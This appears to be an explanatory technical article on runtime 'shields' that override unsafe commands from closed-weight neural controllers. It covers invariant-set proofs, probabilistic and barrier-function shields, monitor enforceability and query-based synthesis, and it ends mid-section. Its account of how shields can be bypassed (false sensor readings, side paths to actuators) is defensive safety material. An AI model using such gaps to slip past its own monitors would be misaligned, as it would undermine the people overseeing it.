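# Black-box shields: enforcing safety on controllers whose weights are closed

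## Controllers, shields and levels of access to a policy

A shield is a small program that checks each command from a controller before it reaches the motors, valves or brakes. Most commands pass through unchanged, but the shield substitutes a safe command for any that could lead to a state the operator has ruled out, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. Engineers first developed the idea for control software and digital circuits that were too complicated to prove correct, and researchers later applied it to neural network controllers.

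Many shields work without access to the controller's internals. For example, a firm might buy a drone autopilot without receiving its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a neural network computes. The firm cannot retrain the network or analyse it mathematically, but it can still put a shield on the network's output.

### The control loop

At each time step, a controller reads the state of the system, meaning the measurements that describe its current condition, and issues a command. The command and anything else acting on the system produce the next state, which the controller reads at the following step.

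*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its example. The state is the water level, and the command opens or closes an inlet valve. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, requires that the tank never run dry or overflow and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear. The controller should save energy within those limits. Nobody has written down how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so the designers want the controller to learn it.

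For systems that a computer samples at a fixed interval $\Delta t$, Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, write the loop as

$$c_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + f(s_t, c_t)\,\Delta t$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $c_t$ is the command and $f$ describes how the environment responds. The function $\pi$, which maps a state to a command, is the policy. The tank needs a looser description than this, because the same level and valve setting can lead to several next levels, depending on how much water people draw.

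A neural policy is a neural network in the role of $\pi$. The controller is the whole product around it, with its software, memory and interfaces. Developers usually produce neural policies by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The policy runs in the environment, often a simulated one, and a reward function $r$ gives a score to each pair of state and command. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the expected value of

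$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, c_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training therefore optimises an average, and a policy with an excellent average can still issue a dangerous command now and then. Designers can add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the reward, but Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this gives no guarantee, even once exploration has ended and the policy takes only the actions it rates best. When Shi and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a self-driving car, they counted between 7 and 182 safety violations per 1,000 with no shield in place.

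### Shields before and after the policy's choice

A shield must enforce the safety specification while interfering as little as possible, since the shielded policy usually performs better than the simpler fallback policy that takes over during an override. A shield that rarely overrides safe commands is called permissive.

The tank example shows why a shield must account for the later effects of an action. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevents the valve from opening whenever the level is above 93 litres, although a tank at 94 litres is in no immediate danger. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, so the tank could reach its limit before the valve is allowed to close.

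A shield can act at either of two points in the loop. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, acts before the policy chooses: it computes the list of safe commands for the current state, and the policy picks one from the list. A post-shield, or post-posed shield, acts afterwards. It receives the command that the policy has chosen, passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it is not. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the two as functions with different inputs and outputs. With $S$ for the set of states and $A$ for the set of commands,

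$$\sigma_{pre}: S \to 2^{A}, \qquad \sigma_{post}: S \times A \to A$$

so that a pre-shield turns a state into a set of permitted commands, and a post-shield turns a state and a proposed command into a single command. The replacement can be as simple as always braking.

The two are close relatives in construction. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives a recipe for turning a pre-shield into a post-shield: compute the same list of safe commands, keep the policy's command if it is on the list, and otherwise take another from the list. (The "black box" in that title is the environment, whose workings are unknown at the start. The policy is not the closed part.)

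They differ in what they require of the policy. A pre-shield is useful only if the policy can take a list of permitted commands as an extra input and restrict its choice accordingly. Some training algorithms have versions that accept such a list, known as a mask, and Koenighofer and colleagues warn that pre-shielding can be hard to integrate where no such version exists. A finished controller typically takes in sensor readings and returns one command. It has no input for a mask, and the buyer cannot add one without changing the policy. A post-shield needs only the state and the command, so it fits. Alshiekh and colleagues name this as its big advantage: it works on a policy that has stopped learning, and nothing in the policy has to change. In code, the shield adds one line to the loop:

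```
repeat:
    state   = read_sensors()
    command = controller(state)
    command = shield(command, state)    # the added line
    send_to_actuators(command)
```

Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the policy output a ranking of several commands, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If the first command is unsafe, the buyer gets the controller's next safe one instead of a generic fallback. This doesn't require access to the weights, but the vendor has to expose slightly more, through an interface that reports more than one command.

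Correcting a controller's commands after it has chosen them can reduce performance. In a comparison in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. A post-shield may force a safe but inferior command, and because it intervenes only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, a problem that *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out to reduce. Koenighofer and colleagues list two further drawbacks, slower exploration and an unclear link between actions and rewards, but both arise during training, so they do not affect a buyer whose controller no longer learns.

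### Three levels of access

"Black box" is a loose term. An integrator, the party that builds a vendor's controller into a larger system, may have more or less access to the controller's policy. The table lists three levels of access, each including the abilities of the levels above it.

| Level | What the integrator can do | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stream access | See the inputs and outputs that occur while the controller runs | Operating a finished post-shield; recording how often it overrides |
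| Query access | Feed the policy chosen inputs and read its outputs | Running the policy in simulation; counting its violations; tuning a shield to it |
| Weight access | Read the weights and compute with them | Retraining the policy; analysing the network mathematically |

Stream access only lets the integrator observe. To run a shield, the integrator must also control the connection between the controller and the actuators, because the shield replaces commands there.

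Building a shield and running it can require different levels of access. Pranger and Könighofer divide the work into an offline synthesis phase, in which software computes the shield, and an online phase, in which the shield checks commands. In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, synthesis uses the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. It needs no access to the policy, so an engineer could finish the tank's shield before anyone had trained a controller. Running the shield then requires stream access.

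Aegis, a method by Shi and colleagues, requires more access at the synthesis stage. Its shield overrides the neural policy's command whenever it differs from that of a simple, verified fallback policy by more than a threshold. To choose the threshold, Aegis runs the neural policy in the environment many times and counts violations and overrides, which requires query access. The finished shield reads only the current state and command. An integrator with only stream access could therefore operate a shield that the vendor or a test laboratory had tuned, but could tune one only by letting the controller drive the real machine.

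### From Simplex to shields for learned policies

The problem of trusting a component from outside the organisation is older than neural policies. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It was intended for factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because any upgrade might halt operations. One scenario in the paper is a plant with controllers from five vendors, each with its own programming interface. Simplex places a trusted safety unit around the new, untrusted software and routes that software's communication with the rest of the system through the unit. The architecture judges controllers by externally observable events: their inputs, their outputs and the state of the plant. Sha and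 colleagues deliberately left the controllers' internal states out of the model so that very different programs could meet the same requirements. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs of their choice. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later stated the rule for commands in a form that also applies to shields. It may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it is enough to tell whether the resulting state would stay within the margin of stability. The system rejects any command that might lead outside the margin and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based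 on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The name "shield" and the automatic construction of shields come from work on digital hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) started with a circuit design too complex to verify and used a handful of critical properties to compute a second circuit that corrects the first one's output. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green moves from one road to the other. Unlike earlier enforcement methods, which could halt a program or delay its actions, this shield has to correct a wrong output in the same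 time step, without access to later inputs.

Bloem and colleagues also defined a "generic" shield, which works for every design that has a given interface and satisfies any properties the designer already knows to hold. It is synthesized without examining the design. They had closed products in mind, such as third-party circuit components, which a user cannot verify by the usual methods because the source code is unavailable.

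Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in a paper first posted in 2017 and published in 2018. The main addition that matters here is their environment model. The traffic-light rules concern only the signals that enter and leave the circuit, so they are enough to build the shield. The tank's rules concern a water level, so its shield also requires a description of how fast the level can rise and fall. Other researchers independently developed related ideas at about the same time. Koenighofer and colleagues single out Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control, which used a theorem prover to establish safety in continuous systems.

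Practical use of shielding has lagged behind the theory. Koenighofer and colleagues describe uses in robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps. Pranger and Könighofer found in 2026 that shielding still had limited use in reinforcement learning, which they blame on the lack of convenient tools and the work of writing environment models.

### The claim about closed weights

Shi and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, write that building a shield and running it both "typically rely only on the inputs and outputs of the policies", not on the network's parameters. They say a shield is therefore "often the only viable option" for dealing with safety violations, particularly when retraining is prohibitively expensive or a third-party vendor restricts access to the parameters.

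The methods described above support the statement about access well, since none of them needs the weights, although "inputs and outputs" covers both stream and query access. The word "typically" is also needed, because Pranger and Könighofer cite a method that first verifies the neural network and then activates the shield only in regions where verification found the policy unsafe. Such verification ordinarily uses the weights.

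The statement about viability has less support. Shi and colleagues offer it in their introduction as a motive for the work, but their experiments do not test it, because they trained all the policies themselves and so had the weights throughout. Whether a shield is the only option depends on what retraining costs and on what else a vendor might agree to do. Both statements also concern only access to the policy. Whether the controller is open or closed, computing the tank's shield requires figures for inflow and outflow, which come from knowledge of the tank.

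## Why the safety guarantee does not depend on the policy's weights

The water tank's shield needs no access to the policy because a short proof about sets of states establishes its guarantee. The proof also shows what the guarantee depends on.

### The invariant argument

$\mathrm{Post}(s,c)$ is the set of states that can follow when the actuators carry out command $c$ in state $s$. This set has several members if the environment can respond in more than one way, as the tank can. Control engineers use the term "disturbances" for outside influences on the next state, such as the demand for water.

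A set $W$ of safe states is an invariant set if every state in it has at least one command that keeps the system inside it, whatever the disturbance:

$$\text{for every } s \in W \text{ there is a } c \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,c) \subseteq W$$

For each state in $W$, the designer picks one such command and calls it $b(s)$. Together these picks make up the fallback policy. The shield passes a command only when every possible next state lies in $W$:

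$$\sigma(s,c) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \mathrm{Post}(s,c) \subseteq W \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $W$, it never leaves, whatever commands the controller issues. To prove this, suppose the system is in $W$ at time $t$ and the controller issues the command $c_t$. If every state in $\mathrm{Post}(s_t,c_t)$ lies in $W$, the shield passes $c_t$ and the next state lies in $W$. If not, the shield substitutes $b(s_t)$, which exists because $s_t$ is in $W$, and the next state also lies in $W$. Since the system starts in $W$, it follows by induction that it stays there at every later time. Every state in $W$ is safe, so the system never violates the specification.

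The argument uses the policy only as the source of $c_t$ and assumes nothing about that source. It could be a neural network, a random number generator, or an attacker who has read the shield's code and is trying to cause a crash. The guarantee would still hold if the vendor replaced the network every night. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) includes this independence in its definition of a shield, which takes as input the history of the run and the policy's latest choice, but not the policy itself.

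The proof covers safety alone. A shield around a random number generator will keep the tank from overflowing, but it won't save any energy.

The argument also requires that the shield always permit at least one command, which is why $b(s)$ must exist for every state in $W$. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar requirement, realizability, for models whose probabilities are uncertain. It requires that a policy that has obeyed the shield so far always be able to continue obeying it.

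### Computing the invariant set

Computing $W$ takes a specification and an environment model. The algorithm begins with $W_0$, the set of all safe states. In each round it removes every state from which no command keeps the system in the remaining set under every disturbance:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{there is a } c \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,c) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

The computation stops when a round removes no states. If the number of states is finite, this must happen eventually, because every earlier round removes at least one state.

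The states that remain form an invariant set, since the last round confirmed that each has a command that leads only to remaining states. This set is the largest invariant set of safe states because it contains all the others. The states of any invariant set of safe states are all present at the start, and while they all remain, each has a command that leads only to states in that set, so no round can remove any of them.

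Using the largest set makes the shield as permissive as possible. Once the system is outside this set, the environment can force a violation whatever the controller and shield do. A shield that guarantees absolute safety must therefore block any command that could lead outside, but it can pass all the others. Heck and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to Alshiekh and colleagues, that for absolute safety one shield can make every policy safe without changing any policy that is already safe.

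Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as a game between the controller and the environment. Their algorithm starts with the unsafe states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force the system into the set collected so far. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions. In their example, a drone flies among buildings in a southwest wind. One cell beside a building counts as dangerous because the wind can turn a move north or east into a collision.

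The algorithm can also remove every state, in which case no shield exists for that specification and model. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

A small example illustrates the rounds. A vehicle has a gap $g$ to a wall and a speed $v$ of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each command changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1, and the gap then falls by the new speed. A command that would take the speed below 0 or above 3 leaves it unchanged. A gap below 0 is a crash. There are no disturbances, so each command leads to exactly one next state. The gap never grows, so the designer only needs to consider gaps up to the starting one.

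The first round removes three states, written here as pairs $(g,v)$:

- From (0,2), even braking leaves a speed of 1, and the gap becomes −1.
- From (0,3), braking leaves a speed of 2, and the gap becomes −2.
- From (1,3), braking leaves a speed of 2, and the gap becomes −1.

The state (2,3) remains after the first round because braking leads to (0,2), which is not itself a crash. The second round removes (2,3) because (0,2) has already been removed and the other two commands keep the speed at 3, causing an immediate crash.

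The third round removes nothing. The tightest remaining state at full speed, (3,3), can brake to (1,2), then to (0,1), and then to (0,0), where the vehicle stands still against the wall. The algorithm stops, and the remaining states are those with

$$g \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers if it brakes at every step, $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1$. The algorithm computes this braking distance from the rules of motion, without being given a formula.

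At (4,2), the shield treats the three commands as follows:

| Command | Next state | In $W$? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1,3) | No | Blocks |
| 0 | (2,2) | Yes | Passes |
| −1 | (3,1) | Yes | Passes |

A simple filter that only checks for a crash at the next step would allow the +1, because the vehicle has not crashed at (1,3). The vehicle would crash one step later, and by then nothing could prevent it.

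### Two policies behind one shield

The fallback command is −1, which is safe everywhere in $W$, and the vehicle starts at (7,0). A hasty policy commands +1 at every step. A cautious policy accelerates the vehicle to speed 1, holds that speed, brakes when the gap is 1 or less, and then keeps the vehicle stopped. The table shows each policy's first eight commands and the shield's replacement for any command it overrides.

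| Step | Hasty policy: state | Command | Cautious policy: state | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7,0) | +1 | (7,0) | +1 |
| 2 | (6,1) | +1 | (6,1) | 0 |
| 3 | (4,2) | +1, replaced by −1 | (5,1) | 0 |
| 4 | (3,1) | +1 | (4,1) | 0 |
| 5 | (1,2) | +1, replaced by −1 | (3,1) | 0 |
| 6 | (0,1) | +1, replaced by −1 | (2,1) | 0 |
| 7 | (0,0) | +1, replaced by −1 | (1,1) | −1 |
| 8 | (0,0) | +1, replaced by −1 | (1,0) | 0 |

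The hasty policy would hit the wall at its fourth command without a shield. The shield prevents any crash by overriding the policy at five of the first eight steps and at every step after that. It never overrides the cautious policy. The vehicle takes different routes under the two policies, but the shield is the same program with the same $W$, and it would give the same guarantee for an untested third policy.

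### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose the brakes fail on one −1 command in a thousand, leaving the speed unchanged. The algorithm treats a failure as a disturbance that might occur every time. A moving vehicle is then never certain to stop, so every state with a positive speed eventually drops out of $W$, and the shield never lets the vehicle move. Koenighofer and colleagues argue for using probabilities when sensors and actuators fail rarely, because ignoring the failures is too optimistic and assuming constant failure is too pessimistic to be useful.

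A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each command over the next $h$ steps:

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,c) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,c)\; p_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,c)$ is the probability that command $c$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $p_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from $s'$ over the remaining $h-1$ steps. The shield passes a command if the command's risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. Because $p_{h-1}$ is a minimum over all possible policies, the calculation again does not involve the vendor's policy. The horizon $h$ might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that without a horizon, even a very rare failure becomes certain in the long run for many systems, and the shield becomes almost as strict as an absolute one.

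For the vehicle at (4,2), with a horizon long enough for it to stop, the command +1 has a risk of 1. The command 0 leads to (2,2), where the vehicle will crash unless the next braking attempt succeeds, so its risk is about 0.001. Braking at once, the command −1, has a risk of about one in a million, because the vehicle crashes only if the brakes fail repeatedly. A threshold of 0.01 permits 0 and −1, while a threshold of 0.0001 permits only −1.

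Unlike $W$, the set of states with a sufficiently safe command is one the system can leave by chance. The shield then needs a second rule. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow only commands whose probability of staying safe is within a fixed margin of the best available.

A more serious weakness is that limiting the risk of each command does not limit the total risk. A controller that takes a new, independent risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of failing. Heck and colleagues measured this problem in a simulated power-management task, where a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. One policy had a 47.9% chance of violating the safety specification, against an overall limit of 1%. A shield that judged each command separately allowed all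 of the policy's commands, so it did not reduce that chance.

Several methods published in 2026 limit the total risk. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own risk budget, and the budgets add up to no more than the overall limit. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, each step could receive 0.001%. The algorithm in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) first permits every command, then calculates an upper bound on the risk from the starting state and removes permissions until the bound is low enough. Every state keeps a command to halt, so the agent always has at least one permitted command. The bound assumes the worst choice among the permitted commands, so it applies to any controller.

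### The price of not knowing the policy

A shield that enforces absolute safety can avoid blocking more than necessary. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general once the specification allows some risk. In their example, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless command and one that certainly leads to failure, and the specification allows a failure probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous command in only one state is acceptable because it fails half the time, but a policy that takes it in both states always fails.

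Suppose the system is in the first state and the policy chooses the dangerous command. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in the second state, which this run will never visit. If the shield blocks the command, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if it would pass the dangerous command in both states, it fails to enforce the limit.

A strict shield can meet the limit without knowledge of the policy, but it will make some unnecessary overrides. An integrator with only query access could avoid these by checking the policy's command in the second state.

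Heck and colleagues use a log of the policy's choices to make a shield somewhat less restrictive. The shield starts by permitting only the safest commands. Their method then goes through the log and permits each choice that keeps the total risk within the limit. The shield can collect the log while it operates, but it must then wait until the end of a run to add permissions. If it added them at every step in the two-state example, it would permit the dangerous command in whichever state it reached, and the policy could then take that command in both states.

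In a simulation of a slippery corridor, with the overall probability of failure limited to 10%, a shield that tolerated no risk allowed 2% of one policy's choices. The version that learned during operation allowed about 20% and kept the failure probability at 10%. If the policy chooses at random, these shields need the probabilities it assigns to its commands as well as the commands themselves, and a vendor's interface may not report those probabilities.

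### Continuous commands and barrier functions

A real vehicle does not have four speeds. When states and commands vary continuously, the designer cannot check states one at a time, but the invariant argument still applies if $W$ can be described by a formula. A barrier function $B$ is such a description: it is zero or positive inside $W$ and negative outside. The shield permits only commands for which

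$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. $B$ may shrink as the system approaches the boundary, but it must shrink more slowly the closer it gets. A quantity that obeys this rule stays above $B(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

For a vehicle whose brakes can slow it by at most $k$ metres per second squared, the braking distance is $v^2/2k$, and a suitable barrier function is the gap that would be left after an emergency stop:

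$$B = g - \frac{v^2}{2k}$$

If the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$. Putting these into the condition gives, for a moving vehicle,

$$u \le k\left(\frac{\alpha B}{v} - 1\right)$$

If $k = 5$, $\alpha = 1$ per second and the speed is 10 metres per second, the braking distance is 10 metres. With a gap of 30 metres, the shield permits any acceleration up to 5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres, it requires the vehicle to decelerate by at least 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 10 metres, it requires full braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside $W$, so the shield always has at least one permitted command there.

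The replacement can stay close to what the controller wanted. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats the learned policy as a black box and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one:

$$\sigma(s,c) = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, U(s)} \lVert c - u \rVert$$

where $U(s)$ is the set of safe commands in state $s$. If the vehicle's controller commands an acceleration of 1 at a gap of 15 metres, the shield sends −2.5 instead of an emergency stop.

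Finding $B$ is the hard part. School physics is enough to derive it for the vehicle, but for a machine with many interacting parts, the designer must propose a function and prove that a suitable command exists at every point of $W$. The condition must also hold at every instant, so a shield that checks commands at fixed intervals needs an extra margin for the motion between checks. Koenighofer and colleagues report several alternatives to barrier functions, including dividing the continuous states into a grid, but note that shields are harder to compute for continuous systems.

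### Models that current tools can handle

The removal algorithm is fast for a given number of states, but the number of states grows quickly as the model includes more variables. The vehicle with 1,000 possible gaps has 4,000 states. Adding a second vehicle with its own gap and speed brings the total to 16 million. Designers therefore leave out anything that does not affect safety. For a delivery drone, Koenighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the location of the destination as examples of what can be left out.

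Published estimates of how large a model tools can handle differ widely. Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best methods handle billions of states, citing a 2020 paper, and add that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer write that their Tempest tool, which computes shields for probabilistic models, is limited to small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They plan to add methods that represent many states at once. To their knowledge, Tempest is the only tool of its kind.

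Heck and colleagues tested shields on models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. Calculating the minimum risks took less than a second, and the shields then checked between about 700 and 3,000 commands a second on one processor core, including simulation time. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. For the shields that certify total risk by removing permissions, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* reports a few seconds of computing per shield on a small grid.

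These speeds would be enough for many controllers, but they are averages. If a machine must receive a command every few milliseconds, even the slowest check has to finish in time. The tests used grid worlds and a simplified power-management problem, so they give little evidence of how hard it would be to shield an industrial machine.

Some newer work estimates the invariant set from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) works backwards in rounds, much like the algorithm above, to find sets in which the system can stay with high probability. The resulting shield can be used with any learning algorithm, and a new set replaces the current one only after passing a certification test.

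### What the proof needs instead of the weights

The invariant proof relies on five things, all of them outside the neural network:

- A safety specification. It must divide states into safe and unsafe ones. Some rules concern the past, such as the three-second rule for the tank's valve, and the state must then include the relevant history. Goodall and Belardinelli do this in general form. They build a small automaton that recognises every sequence of events that breaks the rule, and they add its current position to the state.
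- An environment model. $\mathrm{Post}(s,c)$ must contain every state that can really follow. If the model leaves one out, the shield can pass a command that leads there. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dispense with a model and use a learned estimate of future cost, but their guarantee is then a bound on expected cost that depends on how accurate the estimate is.
- A correct reading of the state. If a sensor reports a gap of 6 when the true gap is 4, the shield expects +1 to lead from speed 2 to the safe state (3,3) and passes it. The vehicle arrives at (1,3) and will crash. Late or incomplete readings can cause the same error. Even with perfect sensors, the program that translates measurements into the model's states has to be right.
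- Control of the only path to the actuators. A command that reaches the motors by another route escapes the check. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, states the equivalent conditions for monitors in computer security: the monitor must receive every relevant step, and the monitored program must be unable to alter the monitor.
- A start inside $W$. No shield can save a vehicle that someone switches on at (1,3). Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a separate rule for such states, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous command, but the guarantee does not cover them.

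An integrator can in principle establish all five without the vendor's weights. The fourth may still require the vendor's cooperation, for example if the controller and the motor drives come in one sealed unit.

### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

The proof concerns requirements that something must never happen. Schneider showed in 2000 why such requirements suit a monitor. He considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism is limited to information about the current run so far, and has none about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

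Three conditions follow. The rule must judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later may redeem it, because the mechanism cannot wait to find out. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, and $r_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $r$, then

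$$r \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that no continuation of } r_{\le i} \text{ is in } \Gamma$$

"The vehicle never hits the wall" is a safety property because a crash is visible at a definite step and cannot be undone. In Schneider's analysis, a rule against leaking secrets is not a safety property, because a single run is not enough to tell whether the rule was broken. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different.

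Schneider excluded tools that analyse the program itself, such as compilers and theorem provers, because they can draw conclusions about all of its possible runs. He left open how much more such tools could enforce. Mathematical analysis of a network's weights is the kind of tool he excluded, while a shield on a closed controller is a monitor in his sense.

A shield replaces a bad command, whereas Schneider's basic monitor halts the program. He regarded the difference as minor, although monitors that can insert and suppress actions can enforce some requirements beyond safety properties. Physical systems bring a greater complication, because halting the program does not stop a moving vehicle. Schneider found a similar obstacle in the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. The rule is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program,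 because time keeps passing. His result that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties therefore gives a necessary condition for enforcement, not a sufficient one. For physical systems, the invariant set supplies the missing condition by identifying the states from which some command can still prevent a violation.

A requirement to reach a goal eventually, called a liveness property, is harder to enforce. No finite stretch of behaviour violates it, because the system might still reach the goal later. Suppose the vehicle must eventually reach the wall at (0,0), but the cautious policy stops at (1,0) and stays there. The policy has not violated the requirement at any step, so the shield never has to intervene. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the main difficulty is that any intervention may be premature, since the policy might have reached the goal by itself.

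A deadline removes the difficulty. If the vehicle must be stopped at the wall after ten commands, the designer adds the number of remaining commands to the state and computes $W$ as before. Under the cautious policy, the vehicle is at (1,0) after eight commands. It needs the two remaining commands, one to move forward and one to stop, so the shield replaces the ninth command with +1. The policy then brakes by itself.

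If the task has no deadline, a shield can at least keep the goal within reach. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. This is enough to ensure that the policy reaches the goal if it is certain to try every permitted command eventually. Some policies do this during training, but a buyer has no reason to assume that a finished product will.

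*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields that enforce all omega-regular objectives, a broad class of requirements on endless runs that includes eventually reaching a goal and returning to it again and again. The shields work on learned policies that assign a probability to each command. Under certain conditions on the environment, the shielded policy's expected reward can come arbitrarily close to the best possible without a shield. The method does not need the policy's weights, but a controller that reports only its final command may not give it enough information.

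## Building a shield by querying the policy

A shield can guarantee safety without any information from the policy, so the usual reason to query the policy is to reduce overrides. If software can compute the largest invariant set, as it can for the vehicle approaching the wall, querying the policy doesn't help, because a shield based on that set is already as permissive as possible. For machines whose states vary continuously, designers can rarely compute the largest set, so they usually pick a simple fallback policy and prove that it keeps the system inside some smaller set of states. The shield then overrides every command that leads out of this certified set, including harmless ones.

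The choice of fallback therefore affects how often the shield intervenes. Suppose the designer of the vehicle's shield could certify only a fallback that never exceeds speed 1, and the certified set contained only states with speed 0 or 1. The shield would override every attempt to reach speed 2, even with the wall far away. A fallback that drove roughly as the policy does, fast in the open and slowly near the wall, could have a certified set covering most of the states the policy visits.

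*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) built shields on this idea, using a method that later work calls VRL. Both VRL and Aegis, a method by Shi and colleagues, need query access to the policy. Aegis builds its fallback without the policy and queries the policy only to tune the threshold for overrides.

### Fitting a simple program to the network

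VRL treats the neural network as an oracle, meaning that the algorithm can submit any state and receive the network's command for it. The designer supplies a sketch, which is a program with some numbers left blank. The main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that must stay upright on a pivot. Its state consists of the angle $\eta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$, and the sketch is

$$P_\theta(\eta,\omega) = \theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$$

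where the algorithm has to find $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A program this simple will not match the network's performance, but it only has to be safe. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a robot under a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

The algorithm sets both coefficients to zero and improves them by random search:

1. It draws a random direction $\delta$ in the space of coefficients.
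2. It runs the program in the simulated environment with the coefficients $\theta + \nu\delta$ and again with $\theta - \nu\delta$, where $\nu$ is a small number.
3. It queries the network at every state these runs reach and scores each run by how closely the program's commands match the network's.
4. It moves $\theta$ along $\delta$ towards the better-scoring version, by an amount proportional to the difference in scores.

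The score of a run is

$$d = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \begin{cases} -\lVert P_\theta(s_t) - \pi(s_t)\rVert & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe} \\ -\mathrm{MAX} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

where MAX is a large penalty. The search thus favours programs that resemble the network and stay out of unsafe states. For the pendulum it produced the program $-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$, which pushes back harder the further the rod leans and the faster it falls.

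The program drives these simulations, so the algorithm needs the network's commands in states that the network itself might never visit. A log of the controller's normal operation would not contain these commands, so this step requires query access, not just stream access. On the simpler test systems, querying the network took most of the time needed to build the shield.

Imitating the network can also help find a safe program. In one test, Zhu and colleagues required the pendulum's commands to stay between −1 and 1. They could not train a linear program directly with reinforcement learning or random search, despite many attempts at tuning. With the network as a guide, they quickly found a linear program that met the requirement.

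### Certifying the program

A program that resembles the network and stayed safe in some simulations might still fail elsewhere, so VRL next looks for a proof. It uses a barrier certificate, a polynomial $E$ that plays the same part as the barrier function $B$ in the previous section but with the sign reversed: $E$ is zero or negative inside the certified set and positive outside. With $S_0$ for the set of possible starting states and $S_u$ for the unsafe states, $E$ must meet three conditions:

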